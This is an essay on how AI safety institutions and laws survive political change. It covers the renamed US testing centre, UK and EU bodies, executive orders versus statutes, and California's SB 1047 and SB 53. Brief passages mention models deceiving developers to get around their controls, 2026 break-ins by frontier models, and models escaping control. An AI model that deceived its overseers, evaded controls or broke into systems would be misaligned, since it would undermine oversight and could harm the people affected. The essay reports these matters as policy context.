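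Closing an agency often doesn't end its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a new board to carry on the remaining functions. The State Department absorbed the functions of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999 (*Adverse consequences of the politics of agency design for presidential management*). Conversely, Lewis does not count a change of name alone as an ending, so an agency can survive in his data after losing its director, budget and freedom to publish.

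A few quiet years also don't guarantee that an agency will survive. *Political learning from rare events* used American agencies from the same period to test the old idea that agencies become safer as they age, and found that the risk of closure did not simply fall with age. The proposed explanation is that politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it to want it gone.

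Executive orders, which a president can issue and revoke without Congress, last longer than their reputation suggests. About three quarters have never been revoked. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Barack Obama nine of Bush's and Donald Trump 11 of Obama's. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) attributes an order's lifespan partly to its fixed features and partly to later politics. But many revocations are only housekeeping. A single Reagan order in 1986 revoked more than 360 old ones, about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's data, and her main effects weaken when she leaves it out. The average is also a poor guide to how long an order will last if the next president has campaigned against it.

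Career officials usually stay when presidents change, while almost all political appointees leave before the new president takes office. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) studied who leaves after an election. Their records covered 3.5 million employees and four changes of president between 1988 and 2011, according to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*. In an early version of the study, reported by Vanderbilt University (2017), yearly departures among the roughly 7,000 most senior career managers rose from 8 to 8.6 percent after an election, and to 10.2 percent in agencies whose outlook clashed with the new president's. If 10.2 percent left every year, 65 percent would remain after four years, compared with 72 percent at the normal rate.

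Bolton and colleagues also offer a model of why officials leave. An official's satisfaction u depends on her pay w and on how far her agency's policy y is from the policy x that she wants:

u = λw − (1 − λ)(y − x)²

y = αx + (1 − α)a

Here λ is how much she cares about pay relative to policy, a is the policy that the president's appointees would choose without her, and α is her influence over the result. Substituting the second equation into the first turns the policy term into

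(1 − λ)(1 − α)²(a − x)²

If an official had half the say (α = 0.5) and new appointees shut her out (α = 0), her dissatisfaction with policy quadruples even if a stays the same. An official who keeps her job after an election may therefore have lost most of what made it worth having. Departure rates don't measure this loss, so they make positions look more durable than they are.

The records also end in 2011, and career posts have since become less secure. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* reports that the senior career service is the smallest it has been in at least 25 years, and that political appointees are leaving in record numbers.

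### The American institute under three names

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department then set up an AI Safety Institute inside its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

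The institute survived the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which moved the emphasis away from safety, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The center continued to test models.

Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, who had held senior posts at the Energy Department and the Office of Naval Research, resigned in July. The department said it expected to name a replacement within weeks, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). An official also said that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary, so his departure alone is weak evidence of political pressure.

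By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In late September, Trump signed an order adopting the term "super intelligence" for AI (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). NIST gave its AI web page that title, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on November 8 that the centre still had no permanent director and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described this arrangement anonymously.

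| Part of the institute | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing | It continues, and the centre has a role in the administration's plans for testing models before release. |
| Company agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models before release. Cooperation continues but is still voluntary. |
| Staff | Some remain, others have left, and three senior officials are due to move to the White House. |
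| Name | The Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" in 2025, and the name changed again in 2026. |
| Leadership | NIST's director has also run the centre since July. |
| Publication | The centre has stopped releasing its research. |
| Independence | Officials report informally to the White House, outside the department that employs them. |

The administration kept the parts of the institute that were useful to it. Any government wants to know whether a new model can hack into power stations, and few people outside AI companies can test for this. Publication and independence mainly benefit people outside the government, including those who want to criticise it.

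Whether this counts as survival depends on what someone wanted the institute for. The move could help if the aim was to have experts near the president in an emergency. Some people told the Associated Press that it might bring more prominence and money to the centre, which receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But for anyone who wanted the institute to warn the public about a dangerous model, the position has lost most of its value. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, and outsiders could not detect this unless the findings were published.

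Unwelcome findings have ended technical agencies before. Lewis gives the example of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. Its cotton price forecasts angered members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community angered Southern conservatives. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other services.

### The British and European bodies

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so no law required Labour to keep it.

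Britain has far fewer political appointees than the United States, so most of the institute's staff had no reason to leave when the government changed. Labour had also supported work on AI safety while in opposition. The election was therefore a mild test, because the institute has not yet faced a government that opposed its purpose. In parliamentary systems, ministers often close agencies their predecessors created, even ones that perform well, and they are more likely to do so when media attention is high.

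The European Union's AI Office has a stronger legal basis. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which became law that summer, gave the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which the office exercises. The office can demand information from companies and test their models, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Removing these powers would require the Commission to propose a change and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments to agree.

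A statute can preserve an office's powers more reliably than officials' willingness to use them. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) expects the AI Act's success to depend on how well the AI Office works, how much support its directorate gives it and whether the responsible commissioner is willing to fine companies during a geopolitical crisis. The act also doesn't cover military systems or models that a company uses only internally. If the most dangerous models never go on sale in Europe, even a permanent office may have little authority over them.

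### Whether Biden's support turned Republicans against AI safety

Some people who lobbied Congress on AI safety think the movement damaged itself by working so closely with the Biden administration. They say the issue was fairly nonpartisan until advocates took technical proposals to the administration, and that Republicans opposed the ones Biden adopted simply because he had adopted them. The advocates had also bypassed Congress, where anything stronger would have needed Republican votes.

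The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. His administration dropped the word "safety" but continued the tests, which also suggests that some of the hostility was to the label and its origin.

But Republicans had other reasons to object. Many dislike regulation in general, companies were lobbying against new rules, and fear of losing to China was growing. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes how Republicans in Congress took their lead from the White House in 2025, so their opposition may have reflected the president's position more than their own views. One lobbyist found that Republican staff that year were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear what the administration thought.

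Later events suggest that the opposition was shallow. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order setting up voluntary vetting of advanced models. That month the House Science Committee advanced a bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, to establish the renamed centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Biden's support probably did hurt the movement's standing with Republicans somewhat, but much of the damage seems to have lasted less than two years. It would still have been serious if the most important decisions had fallen within that time.

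The people who backed Biden's order had a reasonable argument too. They didn't expect Congress to act soon, and they thought that making companies report dangerous test results would give the companies a reason to make their models safer. The order also made such tests a normal part of the discussion. Advocates could have reduced the partisan risk without giving up much by asking some Republicans to endorse the proposals publicly before Biden adopted them.

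### Choosing what to build

An executive order is quick but a later president can revoke it, while a law is slow and may never pass. Let s be the chance that the other party wins the next election and r the chance that it then revokes the order. An order signed today is still in force after the election with probability

1 − sr

If s is 50 percent and r is 80 percent, this is 60 percent. So if only one of them is possible, a bill that would do the same thing is the worse choice when it has less than a 60 percent chance of passing.

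Usually both are possible, but signing the order may make the other party less willing to pass the bill. Let p be the bill's chance of passing without the order, p′ its chance with the order, and m how much the law would achieve compared with the order. The order is a mistake if

m(p − p′) > (1 − p′)(1 − sr)

The left side is the expected loss from the backlash, and the right side is the value of having the order in force when the bill fails. If the order cuts the bill's chance from 50 to 20 percent, the order is still worth signing unless the law would achieve more than 1.6 times as much as the order. A law that could force companies to stop a dangerous release would easily pass that threshold, compared with an order that only made them report. If Congress was never going to pass the bill, p and p′ are both close to zero and signing the order loses almost nothing. Much of the dispute about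 Biden's order is therefore about what Congress would have done without it.

The other route, legislation, has been slow for the American centre. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June 2026 and split it into 11 bills so that different committees could work on them at the same time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", said the pieces could be combined into one bill for a vote in December. If the House passed that bill, it would still need to pass the Senate.

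A law that only names the centre and authorises its budget would make it harder to abolish but would not restore its reports or its independence. Lewis suggests that specific duties, procedures and budget rules may bind later governments better than an agency's structure does. Congress could require an AI testing body to publish a summary of every test within 90 days and let the president dismiss its director only for misconduct, though American courts may not uphold such a limit on the president's power.

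New duties can also make an agency harder to neglect, because they give its supporters in Congress a reason to complain when it stops reporting. In August 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill that would have the centre track how far AI systems can build their successors without people. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* explains that evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, but companies would take part voluntarily.

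People choosing a job face a similar trade-off between power and durability. A political appointee may have a say in the most important decisions, but she will almost certainly leave with the president who appointed her. A career official has less say but a much better chance of still being there in four years. If the critical period will probably begin before the next presidential election, the political post is usually better. If it will begin afterwards, the career post is better unless her party is very likely to win. Bolton and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that junior executives stay longer when an election creates vacancies above them, so a mid-level official may gain influence when the administration changes.

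A technical mandate, such as measuring whether a model can help someone make a virus, is easier to defend than a mandate to decide whether companies should build such models. But the Bureau of Agricultural Economics had a technical mandate too, as does the American centre, and such work becomes contested as soon as its results could cost powerful people money. A testing body is safer if, before its first very unwelcome finding, it has users in both parties and in several departments who would miss its results.

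### Paying for people to work in government

Governments rarely have enough staff who understand AI, and private donors have offered to pay for some. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American organisation that received much of its early money from Open Philanthropy, trains fellows in technology policy and funds their placements in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The host gets an expert at no cost, and the fellow learns how the institution works and gets to know the people there.

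These fellows include the congressional AI advisers in Politico's 2023 report. Critics objected to the donor's ties to leading AI companies. They also feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms such as discrimination, and to licensing rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

Defenders can reply that Congress has used outside fellows since the 1970s, when scientific societies began sending them, and that congressional offices decide whom to accept and what work to give them. Companies already give lawmakers plenty of free advice, so refusing fellows could leave Congress more dependent on the industry. No one has shown that these fellows changed a law in their donor's favour. But a fellow can affect a decision without intending to, by knowing one set of arguments better than the others, and the public has no way to measure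 this.

A fellowship usually lasts only a year or two, so it leads to a durable position only if the host hires the fellow. Suppose a programme places ten people, four of them move into career posts, and a tenth of those four leave each year. After three years, about three will remain. This may still be worth the money if one of them runs a testing programme, but a donor should count the people who stay rather than everyone placed.

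The funding can also become a liability when the administration changes. A new administration that distrusts the donor can easily identify and exclude the people it funded, including some who would have got their jobs without help. Programmes can reduce this danger by publishing every placement, putting fellows in both parties' offices and taking money from several donors. The fellow should also work on whatever her office needs, even if it is unrelated to AI risk, because colleagues who think she serves someone else will stop asking for her opinion.

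### Quiet work with officials

People can also influence government without placing anyone inside it. Charbel-Raphael co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and estimates that 70 percent of its work is invisible to the public, consisting largely of private notes and letters to a single policymaker. He argues that the AI safety movement does too little of this work because it brings no public credit.

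He says a newcomer often arrives with an urgent prepared message and delivers it regardless of what the official needs. This may work with a legislature of several hundred members, where one bad meeting does little harm. But in France only two or three people in the executive decide most questions about AI, and they all know one another, so he prefers to find out what an official there is working on, send short, helpful notes and make introductions. Weeks or months later the official may call with a question closer to the real concern, and the outsider can then speak plainly to someone who trusts her.

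His best examples are small changes to documents. A working group at UNESCO was drafting a report on limits that AI should never cross. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave, so CeSIA wrote the missing section, and the group included it. CeSIA also got questions on whistleblower protection into a questionnaire that the G7 countries send to frontier companies. Such changes need little political capital and remain after the official who accepted them has moved on.

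The evidence for larger effects is weak. Charbel-Raphael lists many important decisions that he attributes to quiet work, including Sunak's conversion to the cause, but says that CeSIA had no part in most of them and that he often doesn't know who did. A colleague pointed out that public pressure may have created the conditions for insiders to succeed, and Charbel-Raphael partly agrees. If the colleague is right, a movement that did only quiet work would find fewer officials willing to listen.

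Access to the executive is also fragile, and he considers this one of the strongest objections to his approach. If each of three advisers has a 40 percent chance of leaving within a year and they leave independently, the chance of losing all three is about 6 percent. If they all leave only when their minister loses office, the chance is 40 percent. Someone who relies on such contacts should also get to know career officials and the opposition's spokespeople, who may be ministers after the next election. Briefing legislators takes longer but spreads the risk. ControlAI, a campaign group, has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers, and no single election is likely to remove them all.

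Quiet work can fail even while an adviser still has access to officials. If she suggests only what they will readily accept, she can succeed often, but only on measures too weak to matter. Charbel-Raphael says that an adviser eventually has to say what she believes about the risks or become a sycophant. If she expects an election to remove her contacts next year, she should tell them what she believes while they can still act, and leave a written proposal with the career staff who will brief their successors.

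## Whether to fight for a law now: California's SB 1047

An adviser who tells officials what she believes may find one willing to put it into a bill. She then has to decide whether to fight for the bill in public, where opponents will organise against it and everyone will see if it fails. The clearest case so far is SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI models that the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

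### What the bill required

Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The version sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. A startup that spent $5 million adapting another company's model would not have counted as a developer.

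The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to secure it against theft and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy it controlled. The developer also had to publish and follow a safety protocol that described its tests and when it would shut the model down. If a model carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the developer could not release it or use it internally for anything beyond training and testing. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

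From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also sue for damages, and courts would consider the quality of the safety protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Employers could not retaliate against employees who reported dangerous models to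 the state, even if the employer had broken no law.

### Anthropic's changing position

Wiener's first version was stricter. It relied on a "positive safety determination", a developer's reasonable belief that its model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He amended the bill repeatedly over the next six months, and Anthropic's letters show what some of the changes achieved.

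On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill in its current form. It promised support only if the legislature made all of its proposed amendments. Its main request was that the state punish companies whose poor safety plans contributed to a catastrophe, instead of telling them in advance how to prevent one. The state could still act before any harm if a company published no plan, lied about its plan or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that it had found its own policy ambiguous in many places when first applying it to a product.

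Wiener accepted several of these requests in August. He removed a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, dropped pricing rules for computing power and narrowed the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. He kept the customer checks, the broad whistleblower protection and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. A smaller Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the computing thresholds. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

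On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, says that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, which was true in July but not in August. Wiener had made large concessions to the frontier company most sympathetic to his aims and received a cautious assessment in return.

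### The coalitions, the votes and the veto

Support came mainly from scientists and campaign groups. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that it required no licence. CalMatters (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, also backed the bill.

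Most of the industry opposed the bill. ThePrint published a report that Google and Meta had written to Wiener about their concerns and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's technological lead. Some of Wiener's fellow Democrats in Congress also objected. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw substantial problems with its basic design.

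The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the final version the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, perhaps because members added or changed votes after the roll call. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists four sponsors, all Democrats, but at least two Republicans in the Assembly voted for the bill. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 to 1, so opposition there grew from one vote to nine even as Wiener weakened the bill.

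Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An override required two thirds of each house, and the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that. His message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), gave three main reasons. By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could create a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. It applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting. It also was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified.

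Newsom's later conduct makes it doubtful that his first reason for the veto, that SB 1047 left out smaller models, was decisive. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties only on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. He may have changed his mind about leaving out smaller models, or what SB 1047 required of companies, and their opposition to it, may have mattered more to him than which models it covered.

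### What SB 53 kept

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | The developer writes, follows and publishes one, and it must meet a standard of reasonable care. | Large developers write, follow and publish one, and mostly decide what it contains. |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable. | Allowed, but the developer must publish a report on the model. |
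| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls. | No requirement. |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026. | No requirement, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators. |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours. | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, plus damages. | $1 million for each violation. |
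| Whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and advisers. | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model. | No requirement. |
| New state board | Yes. | No. |
| Public computing cluster | A group of experts plans one. | The same. |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's duties to plan, disclose and report, but dropped almost every provision that could stop a release or penalize a company in proportion to its size. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million.

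SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. Under SB 1047, a developer had to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 injured nobody, so SB 1047 would have required a report more clearly than SB 53 does.

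SB 53 is much closer to what Anthropic wanted in July 2024. It has the 15-day deadline, narrower whistleblower protection and no new state board or customer checks. Anthropic endorsed it, citing the lessons of SB 1047 and praising its use of disclosure instead of the technical mandates that Anthropic said had "plagued" the earlier bill. But SB 53 lacks the harder incentives that Anthropic had called essential. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak plans and risk only public disapproval, so a law also needed incentives such as stronger liability. SB 53 does have penalties, but they are too small to be much of an incentive.

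### What the fight may have cost

SB 1047 united technology companies, investors and business groups against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and firms that compete with one another all urged Newsom to veto it. In its August letter, Anthropic blamed part of this opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had been slow to see how much burdensome or illogical rules would harm their cause. Anthropic had an interest in this explanation because it would have had to obey those rules. But the Senate votes are consistent with it, and Wiener made his largest concessions only in the last weeks, when many opponents had already come out against the bill.

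Most of these opponents would probably have fought any binding law on frontier models, so the bill more likely sped up their organising than caused it. By 2025 AI companies had far more money at stake and would have had lobbyists in Sacramento and Washington even without the bill. But people who first worked together against SB 1047 may have found it easier to do so again.

The bill also forced possible allies to take a side. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier companies signed a letter supporting it, against the public position of most of their employers. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, publicly opposed it, as did the House Democrats. People who have argued against something in public find it harder to support it later. Yet the fight over SB 1047 didn't stop Newsom, Anthropic, or Li from accepting a weaker law. Newsom later signed SB 53, Anthropic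 endorsed it, and Li helped lead the study that shaped it. They haven't had to decide on another bill as strong as SB 1047, so the fight may still have made them less willing to support one.

The later push to override state AI laws, known as preemption, is the most serious item on the list and the hardest to attribute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot preempt state law on its own.

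The main evidence that SB 1047 caused this push for preemption is that the push came after the bill. SB 1047 never became law, so there was nothing to override. The executive order singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and supporters of preemption complained about the hundreds of AI bills in other states, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Without SB 1047, companies operating in fifty states would still have preferred one set of rules. The bill may have caused some of their urgency by showing them how close a single large state could come to regulating the whole industry, but nobody has shown how much difference it made.

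### What the fight may have gained

Newsom's expert report has the best-documented link to the bill. When he announced the veto, he also announced a panel to give the legislature an analysis of AI's risks, according to California Compute. Its members included Li and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. He needed an answer for people who asked what he would do instead. His administration was already studying some AI risks under a 2023 order, so it would probably have produced something without SB 1047. But a report on frontier models in June 2025 would have been much less likely.

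SB 53 grew out of both the panel's report and SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and in SB 53 he reused SB 1047's provisions on safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a computing cluster. He added most of the rules for developers after the panel had reported, and Anthropic described SB 53 as carrying out the panel's principle of "trust but verify". Without SB 1047, California might still have passed a disclosure law, since 16 companies had already promised in May 2024 to publish safety plans, but it would probably have come a year or more later.

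New York's RAISE Act has a less direct link to SB 1047. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would, like SB 1047, have forbidden the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after an agreement to bring it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The wording is good evidence that California influenced New York, but the bill's sponsors had their own reasons to act, and by 2025 they could also borrow from the European Union's AI Act.

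The only evidence that SB 1047 helped bring about Illinois's SB 315 and the AI measures California passed in 2026 is that it came before them. By then legislators also had SB 53 to copy and a series of alarming incidents to respond to. Crediting SB 1047 with every later state law would, to be consistent, require blaming it for every later attempt to override one.

On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* that the bill had still brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Newsom similarly wrote that it had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Both sides had reason to say this whether or not it was true, since the sponsors wanted to console their supporters and Newsom wanted to soften his refusal. The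 Paris summit a few months later showed how little the conversation had changed some governments' views.

### Wasted or invested

The bill probably had a positive effect in California, because Wiener, who wrote it, got a weaker version through the same legislature within a year, and the same governor signed it. This fits neither the view that requests use up influence nor the view that wins build it, since Wiener lost the first time.

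A stronger version of the "waste" reading is that supporters were right to fight for a law but asked for the wrong things. If Wiener had introduced something like Anthropic's July proposal in February 2024, Newsom might have signed it that autumn. It would have taken effect earlier than SB 53 and included liability, which SB 53 lacks. The opposite reading is that SB 53 looked moderate only because people remembered SB 1047, and that opponents would have fought the smaller bill just as hard if it had come first. Leicht notes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that opponents of AI regulation ultimately shrugged and accepted SB 53. That fits this reading, but it also fits the simpler explanation that SB 53 required little of them.

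Whether the fight was worth it nationally depends on small changes in the chance of a federal law. Let a strong state law have a value of 1 and a weak one w. Let p be the chance that the strong bill becomes law, and let q₀ and q₁ be the chances of getting the weak law without the fight and after losing it. The expected gain from fighting is

p(1 − q₀w) + (1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)w

Suppose w is 0.3, p is 40 percent, and losing raises the chance of the weak law from 30 to 60 percent. The expected gain is then about 0.42. If a strong federal law would be worth 3, the fight was a mistake only if it lowered the chance of that law by more than 14 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who judge the fight by its result can disagree with those who had to decide beforehand. Once the strong bill has failed, the only benefit is the better chance of the weak law, worth 0.09,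 and a 3-point fall in the chance of the federal law, which is too small for anyone to measure, would cancel that.

### The case for pressing ahead

Some advocates think waiting is the larger mistake. The Center for AI Policy, a small American group, lobbied Congress for about two years for a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate the most powerful models. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, considered and rejected three reasons for delay: that nobody is sure which policies would help, that the movement hasn't learned how to lobby, and that it lacks senior politicians.

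On the first, he argued that a company should at least have to consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. The company keeps most of the profit from an early release but bears only part of the harm if the model is dangerous, since most victims never sue and most who do recover little. People don't need to know whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2047 to conclude that there should be some regulation. On the other two, he thought funding and effort could produce skilled advocates, but more years of research would not. By his estimate, American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. A typical congressional aide has perhaps 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so she won't hear about a good proposal unless someone brings it to her.

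The argument is persuasive about whether to do advocacy, but less so about which policies to push for. A policy can be better than nothing and still use up more influence than it is worth, or take the place of a better one. Green-Lowe partly allowed for this. He wanted every bill to have sponsors from both parties, which SB 1047 did not have, and he expected his group's strongest proposal to pass only after a crisis, when Congress would want something already drafted.

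His group's own history also shows a risk in that plan. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, mostly to build relationships for later. It persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills and publicly endorsed about a dozen others, then ran out of money and closed in 2025. People who worked there disagree about how much to blame hiring mistakes and how much to blame donors, who may prefer research because its failures are less embarrassing. The group lost much of the influence it was building for a crisis before the crisis came. Former staff keep some of their contacts and the draft law still exists, but nobody is paid to answer congressional aides' questions.

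### The case for a bargain

Leicht also wants to act soon, but by making a deal with the other side. He expects jobs and children's safety to make AI a major political issue, and he thinks this will push aside everyone who now dominates the debate over frontier models. In his view, people who want faster AI development will lose to a public that distrusts the technology, while people worried about catastrophe will be on the winning side but have little say, because unions and child-safety groups have no reason to use their influence on rules for frontier models.

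He therefore proposed that the two sides make a deal while both still had influence. Congress would override a fairly broad range of state AI laws in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier safety. Writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, since safety advocates already had it. He suggested at least light testing before release, or rules that apply to the largest developers as companies. Negotiators would begin in private, because advocates who openly offered a deal would anger their allies and look desperate to their opponents. He wanted the deal done before the November 2026 congressional elections.

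Safety advocates could instead stay in the larger coalition and add their own clauses to its bills, but Leicht argues that when a bill is close to passing, its sponsors cut whatever has the least support. An industry with large campaign funds may be unable to defeat a popular child-safety bill, but it can get one unpopular clause removed. In his reading of the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium, groups with very different aims could all oppose it because it threatened every state law at once, and they might not support any particular law on frontier AI.

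Some later events count against Leicht. He saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a political issue in its own right, but by the autumn of 2026 the break-ins and Coxon's resignation had made it one. Advocates who had made his deal in 2025 would have given up their strongest leverage, the power to pass state laws, shortly before it became more useful. But this attention has led to a voluntary accord between Trump and six technology companies, and to no binding federal law on frontier safety. Leicht's doubt that public concern leads to such laws has held up better than his forecast of what would concern the public.

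A bargain is also risky because a later administration can leave federal safety rules unenforced, much as the American testing centre stopped publishing its reports, and the states cannot easily get their power back once Congress has overridden their laws. Advocates could reduce this risk by making the override lapse after a few years unless Congress renews it, or by letting states enforce the federal rules themselves.

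State laws also give companies a reason to bargain. Companies will make concessions to avoid rules that differ between states only if some states have passed rules or look likely to. People who fought for SB 1047 and SB 53 therefore made a federal deal more valuable to the other side, whether or not they wanted one. Anthropic may already be preparing for a federal law. Lansing cites a Politico report that in October 2026 the company was quietly promoting a bill that would let the government block a model if there was an imminent risk of it killing more than 50 people. This power is narrower than SB 1047's ban on releases but goes further than anything in SB 53. It is consistent with Anthropic's letter of July 2024, which accepted government action before any harm when a catastrophe was imminent.

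### Questions to ask about the next bill

Supporters of a bill should work out who can stop it at the end and what that person would sign. In 2024 the outcome depended on Governor Newsom, because the Assembly lacked the votes to override a veto. Supporters should try to learn from a governor's staff in the spring which provisions would lead to a veto. If the staff won't tell them, they should assume that the companies are getting a clearer answer.

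Some provisions attract more opposition than their benefits justify. The pricing rules in SB 1047 would have done little to prevent a catastrophe, yet Wiener dropped them only in August. Supporters can still use such a provision as a concession, but they should get a public endorsement in exchange. Anthropic had offered its support only if the whole list of amendments was accepted, and Wiener granted about half of them without getting any promise in return.

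Supporters of a bill should consider what will be left if it fails. SB 1047 left its author with a text to cut down and a governor who had said publicly that he wanted a better bill. A proposal that would leave neither needs a better chance of passing to be worth the same effort. Supporters should also ask what their opponents would have done anyway, and count only the opposition the bill adds as a drawback.

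A weaker bill could make a stronger one harder to pass, because legislators who have voted for a disclosure law may feel that they have dealt with AI. But they may also learn something from the disclosures that makes them want to go further. A weak bill is less likely to block a stronger one if it requires companies to report facts that would justify going further, such as how often their models escape control without hurting anyone.

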